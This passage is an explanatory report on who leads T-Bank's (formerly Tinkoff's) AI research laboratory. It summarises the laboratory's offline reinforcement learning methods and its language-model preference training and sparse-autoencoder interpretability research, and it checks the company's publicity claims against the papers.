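# Who leads AI research at T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff)

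## The laboratory and the people who have headed it

T-Bank is a Russian online bank that was called Tinkoff until 2024. Its parent group, T-Technologies, runs an AI research laboratory whose papers appear at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. The best available evidence, from November 2024, points to Daniil Gavrilov as the laboratory's head. Sergey Kolesnikov founded it and led it before him. No title found from 2025 or 2026 names Gavrilov, or anyone else, as head of the whole laboratory, so it is only a reasonable guess that he still leads it.

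Much of the laboratory's early work was in reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Its later work mostly concerns language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. Two common terms in that later work are alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

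### The bank, the laboratory and their names

Oleg Tinkov founded the bank in 2006. In April 2022 his family sold its stake of about 35% in the parent company to Interros, the billionaire Vladimir Potanin's holding company, and two years later the bank dropped the founder's name. According to AK&M's *T-Bank enters the market of analytical consulting for business* (2025), the bank's data service draws on the transactions of more than 52 million individual clients.

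In August 2023 the laboratory was called Tinkoff Research, and Tinkoff (2023) described it as a two-year-old team with more than 13 papers at major conferences and workshops, which puts its start at around 2021. The company presented it as one of the few Russian groups that do scientific research inside a business rather than under a non-profit organisation. By December of that year the laboratory had four papers at a single NeurIPS (Tinkoff, 2023).

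In the group's results for the first quarter of 2024, which Tinkoff (2024) released in May, the chairman of the management board, Stanislav Bliznyuk, still called the laboratory Tinkoff Research. By 23 July the company was calling it T-Bank AI Research, and it used that name until at least April 2025. T-Technologies' web page *T-Technology Group's AI Research*, from around the start of 2026, uses a third name. The Russian press now uses a plainer one, "the research laboratory of the T-Technologies Group", for instance in CNews' *Исследователи лаборатории научных исследований «Т-Технологий» разработали методы для сокращения вычислений* (2026), an announcement from 28 October.

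### From Kolesnikov to Gavrilov

The evidence that Kolesnikov led the laboratory comes from his own personal page, where he lists the post of Head of AI Research at Tinkoff and writes that he founded and led the department. He had earlier run the bank's language, vision and recommender teams. He gives no dates for these roles, but he mentions more than 20 papers at top conferences. The company counted more than 13 in August 2023 and more than 20 in July 2024. It included workshops, so its count and his may not cover the same papers. If the counts are roughly comparable, he probably stayed until late 2023 or later. He has since moved to another company.

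Gavrilov's best-documented title is head of Omut AI, a joint laboratory of T-Bank AI Research and Central University in Moscow. T-Bank (2024) quoted Gavrilov as its head when it announced the laboratory on 23 July 2024. There is little reason to doubt an employer's dated statement about its own employee, but the title applies to the joint laboratory, not to T-Bank AI Research, the older body behind it.

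The evidence for who headed the older body is a photo caption. *The 4th Young Scientists Congress. Media as a Science-Driven Industry*, a photograph by Maksim Blinov (2024), shows a Gavrilov at a congress in Sirius, on Russia's Black Sea coast, on 28 November 2024. The caption gives his first name as Dmitry and his post as "Head of AI Research Laboratory T-Bank AI Research". It is far more likely that the photo agency got the first name wrong than that two people called Gavrilov held leading posts in the same research group within four months of each other. But this is an inference, and the case for Gavrilov as head depends on it.

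His papers are weaker evidence of his post than the caption, even though the caption probably contains a mistake. In machine learning, the last name on a paper often belongs to the senior researcher, but authors follow this custom loosely. The last author may head one of several teams, or may be a university supervisor with no post at the company. Papers also come out months after the work, and by then people may have changed jobs. A title stated with an employer and a date outweighs a run of last authorships because it is a claim about the post itself, which other people can check. Authorship is still useful for showing who was active, when, and with whom.

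Daniil Gavrilov's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, listed 15 papers in May 2026, the latest from March, and linked him to two company accounts, T-Bank-AI and T-Tech. The papers include those on LIMe and KronSAE, two methods that the company promoted in October 2026 as the laboratory's work. He was therefore very probably still doing research with the group in early 2026. The profile gives no job title, so it doesn't show whether he was still running the laboratory.

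On 10 April 2025, T-Bank (2025) named Nikita Balagansky as head of the laboratory's LLM (large language model) Foundations group, and on 25 April T-Bank (2025) named Boris Shaposhnikov as head of its AI Alignment group. In each announcement, the company quoted the group head but nobody more senior.

### Omut AI and the universities

*Omut* is Russian for a deep pool in a river, and the company chose the word as a play on deep learning. T-Bank gave the new laboratory three lines of research:

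- AI Alignment, which would combine language processing with reinforcement learning to keep the behaviour of AI predictable, under human control and in line with people's needs and values.
- LLM Foundations, a search for more efficient designs for language models built from scratch, and for ways to improve their reasoning.
- Multimodal AI, meaning general models that work with text, sound and images.

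The first two are also the names of the groups that Shaposhnikov and Balagansky led nine months later. This suggests that Omut AI was more a part of the laboratory's language-model programme that included students than a separate institution. If so, going from "head of Omut AI" to "head of the laboratory" was a small change, which makes the caption from Sirius easier to believe.

The students came from Central University, a new institution licensed in July 2023 to offer bachelor's and master's degrees. Its backers include T-Bank, the state nuclear company Rosatom, the telecoms operator MTS and the internet company VK. Students who did well in an internship at Omut AI could join T-Bank AI Research, and the laboratory's researchers were to design and teach courses at the university. The company promised to publish the results openly. Gavrilov justified the project partly on national grounds,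 arguing that Russia needs its own research on the fundamental questions of AI, both to set global technological trends and to build advanced systems for use at home.

The laboratory's tie to the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), one of Russia's main technical universities, dates back to at least August 2023, when Tinkoff described a Tinkoff research laboratory at MIPT supervised by the Tinkoff Research team. Kolesnikov, an MIPT graduate, says his work included overseeing that student laboratory and a joint doctoral programme.

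### The R&D centre and the four teams

A March 2025 announcement placed the MIPT student laboratory under a different body, which complicates the question of who is in charge. T-Technologies (2025) wrote that it was opening an R&D centre with Stanislav Moiseev as director, and that the centre's team supervised the laboratory together with MIPT. The students there worked on recommender systems, reinforcement learning, computer vision and language models. The announcement did not mention T-Bank AI Research, which had worked on the same subjects.

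The centre had a different programme, focused mainly on data storage and processing, engineers' productivity (including an AI assistant for writing code), information security, and fundamental research on algorithms. Dozens of people worked there, some of them outside researchers. In the two announcements of April 2025, a month after the centre opened, the company still presented T-Bank AI Research as a separate laboratory and did not mention the centre.

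By July 2026 the two programmes shared a page. On its research site T-Technologies describes four teams:

- Foundational AI Research works on language models. Its topics are interpretability, alignment, better model architectures, models that handle more than text, and reinforcement learning for language models.
- Recommender Systems predicts what a customer will buy or want next. The team also studies how to keep recommendations reliable when the data shift, and how to adapt them in real time through reinforcement learning.
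- Algorithm Design and Distributed Computing develops methods for processing very large graphs, for optimisation problems that are hard to solve exactly, and for analytics spread over many machines.
- Engineering Productivity and AI for SDLC applies AI to the software development life cycle, from coding and testing to security and maintenance, with the aim of building systems of several autonomous agents.

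The company names no lead for any of these teams. The first team's topics closely match those of the Omut AI programme, so Gavrilov is the obvious candidate to lead it, with Balagansky and Shaposhnikov heading groups inside it. This too is an inference from subject matter.

The list also differs from the one on T-Technologies' earlier page, which had five fields: language processing, reinforcement learning, recommender systems, computer vision, and reinforcement learning for recommender systems. Computer vision and reinforcement learning no longer have their own headings, though the first two teams use reinforcement learning as a tool. The algorithms and engineering teams are new to the list, and both subjects belonged to the R&D centre in 2025.

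The simplest explanation is that the group has combined the laboratory and the R&D centre, at least on its website. In that case Moiseev, if he is still director, may rank above Gavrilov. AI research as a whole and language-model research would then have different leaders. But the group has published no organisation chart that would settle this, and a shared web page is weak evidence that the two units have the same head.

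### The AI Centre

The bank also has an AI Centre, which builds models and AI products for the company and is easy to confuse with the laboratory. The two have worked together on Turbo Alignment, a free library of tools for adapting language models to business tasks. The Centre released it in October 2024, and T-Bank (2024) credited the laboratory's scientists with contributing. Six months later the laboratory added the method from Shaposhnikov's announcement to the library.

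The company nevertheless credits their work separately. On 26 October 2026 it presented two training methods as the work of the bank's AI Centre, according to CNews' *Исследователи ИИ-центра «Т-Банка» разработали новые методы обучения моделей для снижения затрат* (2026). Two days later it presented LIMe and KronSAE, which CNews attributed to the research laboratory of the T-Technologies Group.

Who runs the Centre in 2026 is unconfirmed. Pavel Kalaidin ran it earlier. He writes that he joined Tinkoff in November 2020 as Director of AI, responsible for its AI strategy and for managing the Tinkoff Center for AI technologies. In October 2024, Artem Bondar headed language processing, a post within the Centre. ITMO News' *AI Center at T-Bank* covered a lecture in which Konstantin Markelov, speaking as vice president for business technologies, talked about the bank's AI assistants.

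Anatoly Potapov is head of the LLM project at T-Bank, according to an October 2025 profile in The Org, a business directory. The project includes the teams for pre-training (the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text), alignment and applied work. Potapov joined the company in 2018 as a language-processing engineer. This is a senior post over the company's own models, but a directory profile is weaker evidence than a company release, and it does not identify Potapov as head of the Centre. The word "alignment" in the title also does not show that Potapov belongs to the research laboratory, where Shaposhnikov headed the AI Alignment group that spring.

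## Reinforcement learning from recorded data, 2021 to 2024

The laboratory first became known for training simulated robots from recorded data. Sergey Kolesnikov and Vladislav Kurenkov began publishing together on the subject in October 2021, and Alexander Nikulin and Denis Tarasov became the other regular authors. Their two best-known methods, SAC-RND and ReBRAC, did well in the team's tests, though the company's publicity overstated both results. Kurenkov and Nikulin later moved to AIRI, a research institute in Moscow, and most of the work moved with them.

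### Why a fixed record causes trouble

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of such steps, which another agent or a person produced, and cannot act while it trains. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive.

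The methods here train two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the actor chooses actions with high estimates. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the actor would take in the next state $s'$.

However, $a'$ may not appear in the data, in which case the critic's estimate of its value can be far too high. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, it tends to choose these overestimated actions, and the inflated values feed back into the targets for earlier steps. An offline agent can't correct the estimates by trying the actions and getting poor rewards, as an online agent would.

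Most remedies penalise unfamiliar actions. Before SAC-RND, the best scores came from ensembles, which train many critics and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an action is unfamiliar. One ensemble method, SAC-N, needed as many as 500 critics on some tasks.

### SAC-RND: prediction error as a warning

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the ensemble with a pair of networks. One network, the prior $\bar f$, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor $f$, learns to reproduce the prior's output for the states and actions in the dataset. The penalty is the predictor's squared error:

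$$b(s,a) = \lVert f(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2$$

The predictor is trained on the actions in the data, so its error is small for similar actions and larger for others. SAC-RND subtracts a multiple of this error from both the critic's target and the actor's objective.

Earlier researchers had concluded that this error could not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the main experiment and found that it could, about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. The problem was that training failed to move the actor towards actions with a low penalty when the prior simply took the state and action joined end to end. The team therefore used the state to scale and shift the prior's internal signals, a technique called FiLM. In a small demonstration problem, the gradients that guide the actor then pointed smoothly towards the right action from everywhere.

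The main test was D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a score of 100 means expert level. On its simulated walking and running tasks, SAC-RND averaged 85.2. The best other method without an ensemble averaged 73.6, and the three ensemble methods averaged between 84.4 and 85.7. So SAC-RND roughly matched the ensembles with less computation.

### ReBRAC: an old method with better settings

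In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the field's recent progress came from small design choices. They started from TD3+BC, a 2021 method that only adds a term to the actor's objective for imitating the data, and added a penalty to the critic as well. The idea of penalising both networks came from BRAC, a 2019 framework, so they called their method ReBRAC, for "revisited BRAC".

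The actor $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q_\theta(s,\pi(s)) - \beta_1(\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

where $D$ is the dataset. The first term rewards actions that the critic rates highly. The second grows with the squared distance between the actor's choice and the action in the data.

The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma\left(Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - \beta_2(a'-\hat a')^2\right)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

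Here $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, $a'$ is the actor's next action and $\hat a'$ is the next action in the data. If the two actions differ, the target falls, so the critic learns a lower value for actions that lead to states where the actor departs from the data. BRAC used one weight for both penalties, while ReBRAC has two, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which the team tuned separately for each dataset.

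The other changes all came from recent papers:

- The networks have three hidden layers instead of two.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, keeps the critic's values from running away on unfamiliar actions.
- On the walking and running tasks, each training step uses 1,024 examples instead of 256.
- On the maze tasks, $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999. An attempt can last 1,000 steps with a reward only at the end. At 0.99 that reward shrinks to about 0.00004 of its value by the first step, and at 0.999 more than a third of it remains.

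The team tested ReBRAC on 51 datasets. Thirty-six came from D4RL, in three groups: Gym-MuJoCo (walking and running), AntMaze (a four-legged robot finding its way through a maze) and Adroit (a robotic hand that turns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball). After tuning on four random starting points, the team reported results on ten new ones, which guards against choosing settings that did well only by chance. The means in the table are simple averages of the three groups.

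| Method | Gym-MuJoCo | AntMaze | Adroit | Mean | Hours per run, Gym-MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 | 54.8 | – |
| IQL | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 61.5 | 1.8 |
| SAC-RND | 82.6 | 60.9 | 12.9 | 52.1 | 1.8 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 72.2 | 0.4 |

The other 15 datasets show the robot's surroundings as images. ReBRAC averaged 35.5 on these, compared with 30.4 for the next best method and 30.3 for plain imitation of the data.

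The team removed the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the actor's penalty, the D4RL mean fell from 72.2 to 11.4, and without layer normalisation it fell to 38.0. Going back to two hidden layers lowered the mean by about 10 points, with nearly all of the loss on AntMaze. Restoring the old discount factor cut the AntMaze score from 75.3 to 21.0. Removing the critic's penalty, the main difference between ReBRAC's equations and those of TD3+BC, lowered the mean by less than one point, as did forcing both penalties to share a weight. TD3+BC with any one of the changes reached at most 61.9, so no single change was enough to match ReBRAC.

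ReBRAC needs tuning, which is a practical weakness because learning from recorded data is meant for problems where trials are expensive. With one randomly chosen setting, it scored below IQL on Gym-MuJoCo (62.0 against 65.0) and Adroit (44.1 against 53.1), although it was far ahead on AntMaze. It needed about ten trials in the simulator to reach its best results.

### What the company's figures compare

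In December 2023 Tinkoff announced that ReBRAC trained AI four times faster and 40% better than every existing method on offline benchmarks. The speed claim is fair for SAC-RND and IQL, which took 1.8 hours per run compared with 0.4 for ReBRAC, but it is wrong for TD3+BC, which took half as long as ReBRAC. Some of the speed advantage over IQL may also come from software, because the team wrote ReBRAC in JAX and ran IQL in PyTorch. Nikulin and colleagues noted that JAX is typically much faster for small networks.

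Tarasov and colleagues give no 40% figure. It most likely comes from comparing ReBRAC's average score of 72.2 with the 52.1 of SAC-RND, which the company named as the previous leader. That is a 38% lead, and most of it comes from Adroit, where SAC-RND did very badly. ReBRAC's lead over IQL, its closest rival on the same average, is 17%. ReBRAC did lead IQL by 40% in another test, in which agents continued training in the simulator after learning from the data, finishing at 91.1 to IQL's 65.1.

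Neither comparison includes ensemble methods, some of which scored higher. EDAC averaged 85.2 on Gym-MuJoCo, against 81.2 for ReBRAC, and MSG scored 80.5 on AntMaze, against 76.8 for ReBRAC. The researchers claimed the best results only among methods without ensembles. The company also wrote that ReBRAC was the first method to beat the expert in more than half of trials. That seems inconsistent with the paper, in which ReBRAC's average score exceeds 100, the expert's level, on 14 of the 36 D4RL datasets.

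Tinkoff's claims for SAC-RND had even less support. In August 2023 the company said the method trained robots 20 times faster and 10% better than all existing alternatives. Nikulin and colleagues reported that a million updates took 19.6 minutes with SAC-RND and 424 minutes with an ensemble of 500 critics, a ratio of about 22. But 500 critics is an extreme case. An ensemble of 20 took 29.7 minutes, and TD3+BC was faster than SAC-RND at 11.2 minutes. The scores don't show a 10% lead over all alternatives, since SAC-RND was level with the ensembles on Gym-MuJoCo and trailed MSG on AntMaze by 76.6 to 83.6.

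The August release also presented as fact that the earlier conclusion against random networks resulted from a predictor with too few layers. Nikulin and colleagues suspected this because they had found such a predictor in the earlier researchers' public code, but they drew no firm conclusion because they did not know which settings had produced the published results.

### CORL, the code library

The group's most reusable product may be CORL (Clean Offline Reinforcement Learning). In *CORL* (2022), Tarasov, Nikulin and three colleagues, all at Tinkoff, put each algorithm in a single file with its settings and test code. Their version of one method, Decision Transformer, is 540 lines long, while the original is spread over more than ten files. The single-file design duplicates code, but it lets a researcher read or change a whole method in one place, which is a considerable advantage in a field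 where small implementation details can decide a result.

The library also includes full training logs. In its results, CQL's published settings performed worse on most tasks than its creators had reported. ReBRAC had the highest average score, 76.0 against 62.0 for the runner-up, though the same team developed ReBRAC and ran the tests. corl-team, the GitHub account that now maintains CORL, has also posted tests of continued training. In these, ReBRAC again made large gains on Adroit, but its AntMaze average fell from 80.0 to 78.9, whereas in the original paper it rose from 75.7 to 85.2.

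CORL (Clean Offline Reinforcement Learning) has 1,365 stars and 171 forks on GitHub, according to Gitpedia. Stars measure interest, and forks are copies that other people have made, usually to modify. Both suggest an audience well beyond the bank. Tinkoff said researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Google DeepMind were citing the laboratory's papers, which is plausible but comes from the company itself.

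### Where the group went

Author order roughly indicates who did what. On Vladislav Kurenkov's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, the series starts with a paper by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov on how to report offline results when researchers can try only a few policies. Nikulin is first author on SAC-RND, and Tarasov on ReBRAC and CORL. Kolesnikov is last author throughout, and also on papers from the same years about recommender systems and image retrieval, which is consistent with heading a whole department. Kurenkov seems more likely to have led the reinforcement learning work itself, but no job title confirms this.

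In December 2023 the group turned to *in-context* reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on records of many agents learning many tasks. The model can then learn a new task from its own recent attempts, without changing its weights. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) built *XLand-100B*, a dataset for this training that contains learning histories from nearly 30,000 tasks. Collecting it took 50,000 hours of GPU time, and the common methods they tried on it still struggled with new tasks.

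That paper is also the best evidence of the move. In mid-2024, dblp listed six authors, with Kolesnikov last. Another version, probably a later revision, has four. It lists Nikulin, Kurenkov and Ilya Zisman at AIRI, and only Alexey Zemtsov at T-Tech, a name the bank's group uses for its technology business. Kurenkov is last and Kolesnikov is absent. Nikulin and Kurenkov both listed Tinkoff as their affiliation in 2023, so they left between then and the revision, most likely around 2024. Tarasov's later employer is unconfirmed. His last joint paper with Kurenkov on dblp dates from June 2023.

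Kurenkov's GitHub page shows the ReBRAC and SAC-RND projects as read-only public archives under the old tinkoff-ai account. The in-context projects are under corl-team, as is the active copy of CORL. The original CORL repository can no longer be updated. By May 2026, Kurenkov's Hugging Face page listed reinforcement learning as an interest and linked to a site called dunnolab.ai.

Kolesnikov now describes himself as head of applied research at "Shadow Startup" but doesn't say when he started. He is named on a paper from June 2024, but he may already have left the bank by then. If the Sirius photo caption is right about Gavrilov's post, Kolesnikov was no longer head of the laboratory by November 2024.

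The laboratory itself has probably stopped this research, since none of the four teams listed on the T-Technologies site in July 2026 works on offline reinforcement learning for robots. Zemtsov's affiliation is the only sign that the link continued after the move.

The corl-team page still offered ReBRAC among its offline algorithms in August 2026, and *Vintix II* (2026), a paper on in-context reinforcement learning, cites the group's December 2023 work on agents whose set of possible actions changes. ReBRAC's scores date from 2023, when it was tested against methods from that year or earlier. They are good evidence that it was a leading simple method at the time, but they don't show how it compares with the offline methods of 2025 and 2026.

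## Alignment and interpretability of language models

As the reinforcement learning group moved to AIRI, language models became the laboratory's main subject. Daniil Gavrilov is last author on nearly all of the language model papers. Alexey Gorbatovski and Boris Shaposhnikov are frequent co-authors on alignment, and Nikita Balagansky and Yaroslav Aksenov on interpretability and model design. Most of the alignment work aims to improve the quality of answers rather than their safety. The interpretability work depends on sparse autoencoders, a tool whose value researchers now dispute.

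### The recurring authors

Gorbatovski is first author and Shaposhnikov second on both main alignment papers, *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). The corresponding author, who answers questions about the work and has often run the project, is Shaposhnikov on the earlier paper and Gorbatovski on the later one. This fits Shaposhnikov's title in April 2025, head of the AI Alignment group. Gorbatovski appears from the papers to be a lead researcher in the same group, but that title is unconfirmed.

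Balagansky, who headed the LLM Foundations group that April, is corresponding author of *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tracing features through a model. According to dblp, Balagansky was also first author of two other interpretability papers at 2025 conferences. Aksenov, whose title is also unconfirmed, is corresponding author of the papers on KronSAE and LIMe, the two methods the company promoted in October 2026.

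The KronSAE paper doesn't follow the usual author order. Its current version, which cites work from 2026, lists Balagansky last and Gavrilov fourth of five, so Balagansky may now supervise some projects directly.

After the March paper on Hugging Face, Gavrilov was last author of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026), the latest dated evidence of his work with the group. All six authors give T-Tech as their affiliation.

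### How DPO works

Developers often improve a language model with preference data. Each example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a judge preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the judge rejected. The older approach trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the pairs directly. It minimises

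$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ shows how much more likely the answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $\rho$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $\rho$ for the rejected one.

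The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. In practice, both usually become less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the data, which no judge has compared. Past a certain point, moving further from the reference model makes the trained model worse, a problem called overoptimization. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the model has trouble recovering because the loss curve flattens as the gap grows.

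A fixed reference can also weaken the training signal on pairs that need correcting. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference as a constant offset for each example, and the offset has this effect when the reference ranks a pair in the wrong order.

### Updating the reference model

The laboratory's remedy was to let the reference move, in one of two ways. *Blending* mixes the parameters of the model in training into the reference after every step:

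$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

*Replacement* copies the model over the reference once every $\tau$ steps:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \pi_\theta$$

After a replacement, the two models are identical again, so the loss returns to 0.69 and training restarts on the steep part of the curve. The team called this method TR-DPO, for "trust region", and applied the idea to two related methods, IPO and KTO. *sDPO* (2024), published a month earlier, also changed the reference model, moving to better-aligned ones in stages.

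The first tests used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. For 500 test prompts, GPT-4 chose between the answers of a model trained with an updated reference and one trained with a fixed reference. Across all three methods, replacement won more often than it lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and blending did so in 10. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model on summaries, TR-DPO with replacement won 49.4% of the time and lost 41.0%, while blending won 40.0% and lost 47.8%. On 500 prompts, a gap of less than about eight points could easily be chance, so these tests favour replacement but give little evidence that blending helps.

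The results with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, were stronger. The table shows percentage win rates against a fixed opponent on two general benchmarks, again with GPT-4 as judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. "Base" models had only basic instruction training before this step, while "Instruct" is Meta's finished assistant.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Base | Arena-Hard, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
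|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, blending | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, replacement | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, blending | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, replacement | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO, blending | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, replacement | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

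The team took the scores for plain DPO, IPO and KTO from another group's paper, whose set-up it copied. When the laboratory later tuned DPO itself for a 2025 comparison, DPO scored 19.0 on Arena-Hard with the same training datasets and the slightly newer Llama 3.1. That is closer to TR-DPO's 20.2 and 21.3 than to the 15.9 from the other group's paper. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but some of TR-DPO's reported gain probably comes from a weak baseline.

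The best settings also differed between tests. The Pythia tests used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$, and the Llama tests used $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$, so a new user would have to tune both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written outside the bank, explains the method alongside code for TRL, a common library for training language models.

### What separates the methods

By 2025 researchers had proposed many alternatives to DPO, most of which they claimed were better. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, including DPO, under the same conditions. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine instruction training and preference training in a single stage and have no $\beta$. The team gave each a separate instruction-training stage and added $\beta$. On Llama 3.1, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8 to 24.1, about level with DPO's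 23.4, but raised ASFT's only from 14.5 to 16.4.

After tuning, the clearest difference was between *pairwise* and *pointwise* methods. A pairwise method such as DPO uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so it treats scores of 5 and 3 the same as 105 and 103. A pointwise method raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score separately, so it would keep lowering the 3 even though the answers are already ranked correctly.

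On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the four pointwise methods between 13.5 and 17.3. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, this one produced the largest gap. Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, showed the same separation. Whether a method calculated its scores by comparison with a reference model or from the odds of an answer made no consistent difference.

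The advantage disappeared when tasks were very easy or very hard for the model. On simple summaries, all eight methods won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. On general tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, the results overlapped. The team suggests that pointwise methods use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt, which leaves less for difficult pairs. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones it has too little for either approach to benefit. Small artificial experiments and an analysis of real data support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

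The more practical finding is that the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with only 5–10% of the roughly 208,000 instruction examples. The comparison covers only training on fixed datasets. None of the eight methods updates its reference model, so the comparison doesn't show how much TR-DPO adds to a well-tuned DPO.

### Sparse autoencoders and KronSAE

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the original list.

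In an invented example with two numbers and three features, the feature directions are (1, 0) for place names, (0, 1) for plurals and (0.6, 0.8) for fashion. The list (3, 4) could be place names at strength 3 plus plurals at strength 4, or fashion alone at strength 5. Sparsity favours the second option because it uses only one feature. Real dictionaries have thousands of features, and researchers usually ask another language model to describe each one from the texts that activate it.

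A standard encoder checks the list against every feature separately, which is expensive. KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, builds features out of shared parts. It divides the dictionary into groups, each with $m$ "base" detectors and $n$ "extension" detectors. Every pair of a base $u_i$ and an extension $v_j$ gives one feature:

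$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{u_i v_j} \quad \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A feature can therefore be active only when both of its parts are active. With $m = n = 4$, each group needs 8 detectors for its 16 features, so a dictionary of 16,384 features needs 8,192 detectors.

One base detector in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, responded to a mixture of the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Pairing it with an extension for regions and directions produced a feature for geographical divisions, and pairing it with one for spiritual concepts produced a feature for consciousness and metaphysics. A third extension, for distinctive names and abbreviations, produced a feature for steroids and hormones. Neither the detector nor the extension explains that result, so the "both parts" account is incomplete.

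In tests on Gemma 2 2B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, KronSAE cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance, a measure of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the original numbers. It also tended to reduce *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" fails to respond to "Lion" because a narrower feature responds to it instead. But when combined with JumpReLU, another way of deciding which features are active, KronSAE rebuilt the numbers less accurately than the standard version, with explained variance of 0.790 against 0.813 at one setting.

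### Tracing features across layers

An autoencoder trained on one layer doesn't show where its features came from, so Laptev and colleagues compared each feature's direction with the features in the previous layer's output and in the two components that modify it, attention and the MLP (a small feed-forward network). A close match suggests that the model carried the feature forward if it is only with the previous layer, or that a component created the feature if it is only with that component. Linking these matches across layers maps how a feature develops. The matching uses only the autoencoders' weights, so it needs no new text.

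For example, a feature in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B had a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its closest match in the previous layer, which concerned dark matter. From there the chain of features shifted towards measurement but kept its link to quantum physics. Another map may explain why other researchers unexpectedly got text about fashion when they boosted a feature for London, since that feature's predecessors in earlier layers were about fashion.

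To test for cause and effect, the team removed a feature's closest match and checked whether the feature switched off. This worked much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest matches. When the team then tried to suppress talk of scientific concepts in the model's answers, intervening in several layers worked better than changing only the initial features. Boosting topics through several layers made them more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

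The maps have large gaps. In Gemma, the most common result was that none of a feature's matches was active. The team labelled these features "From nowhere".

### Do the features mean anything?

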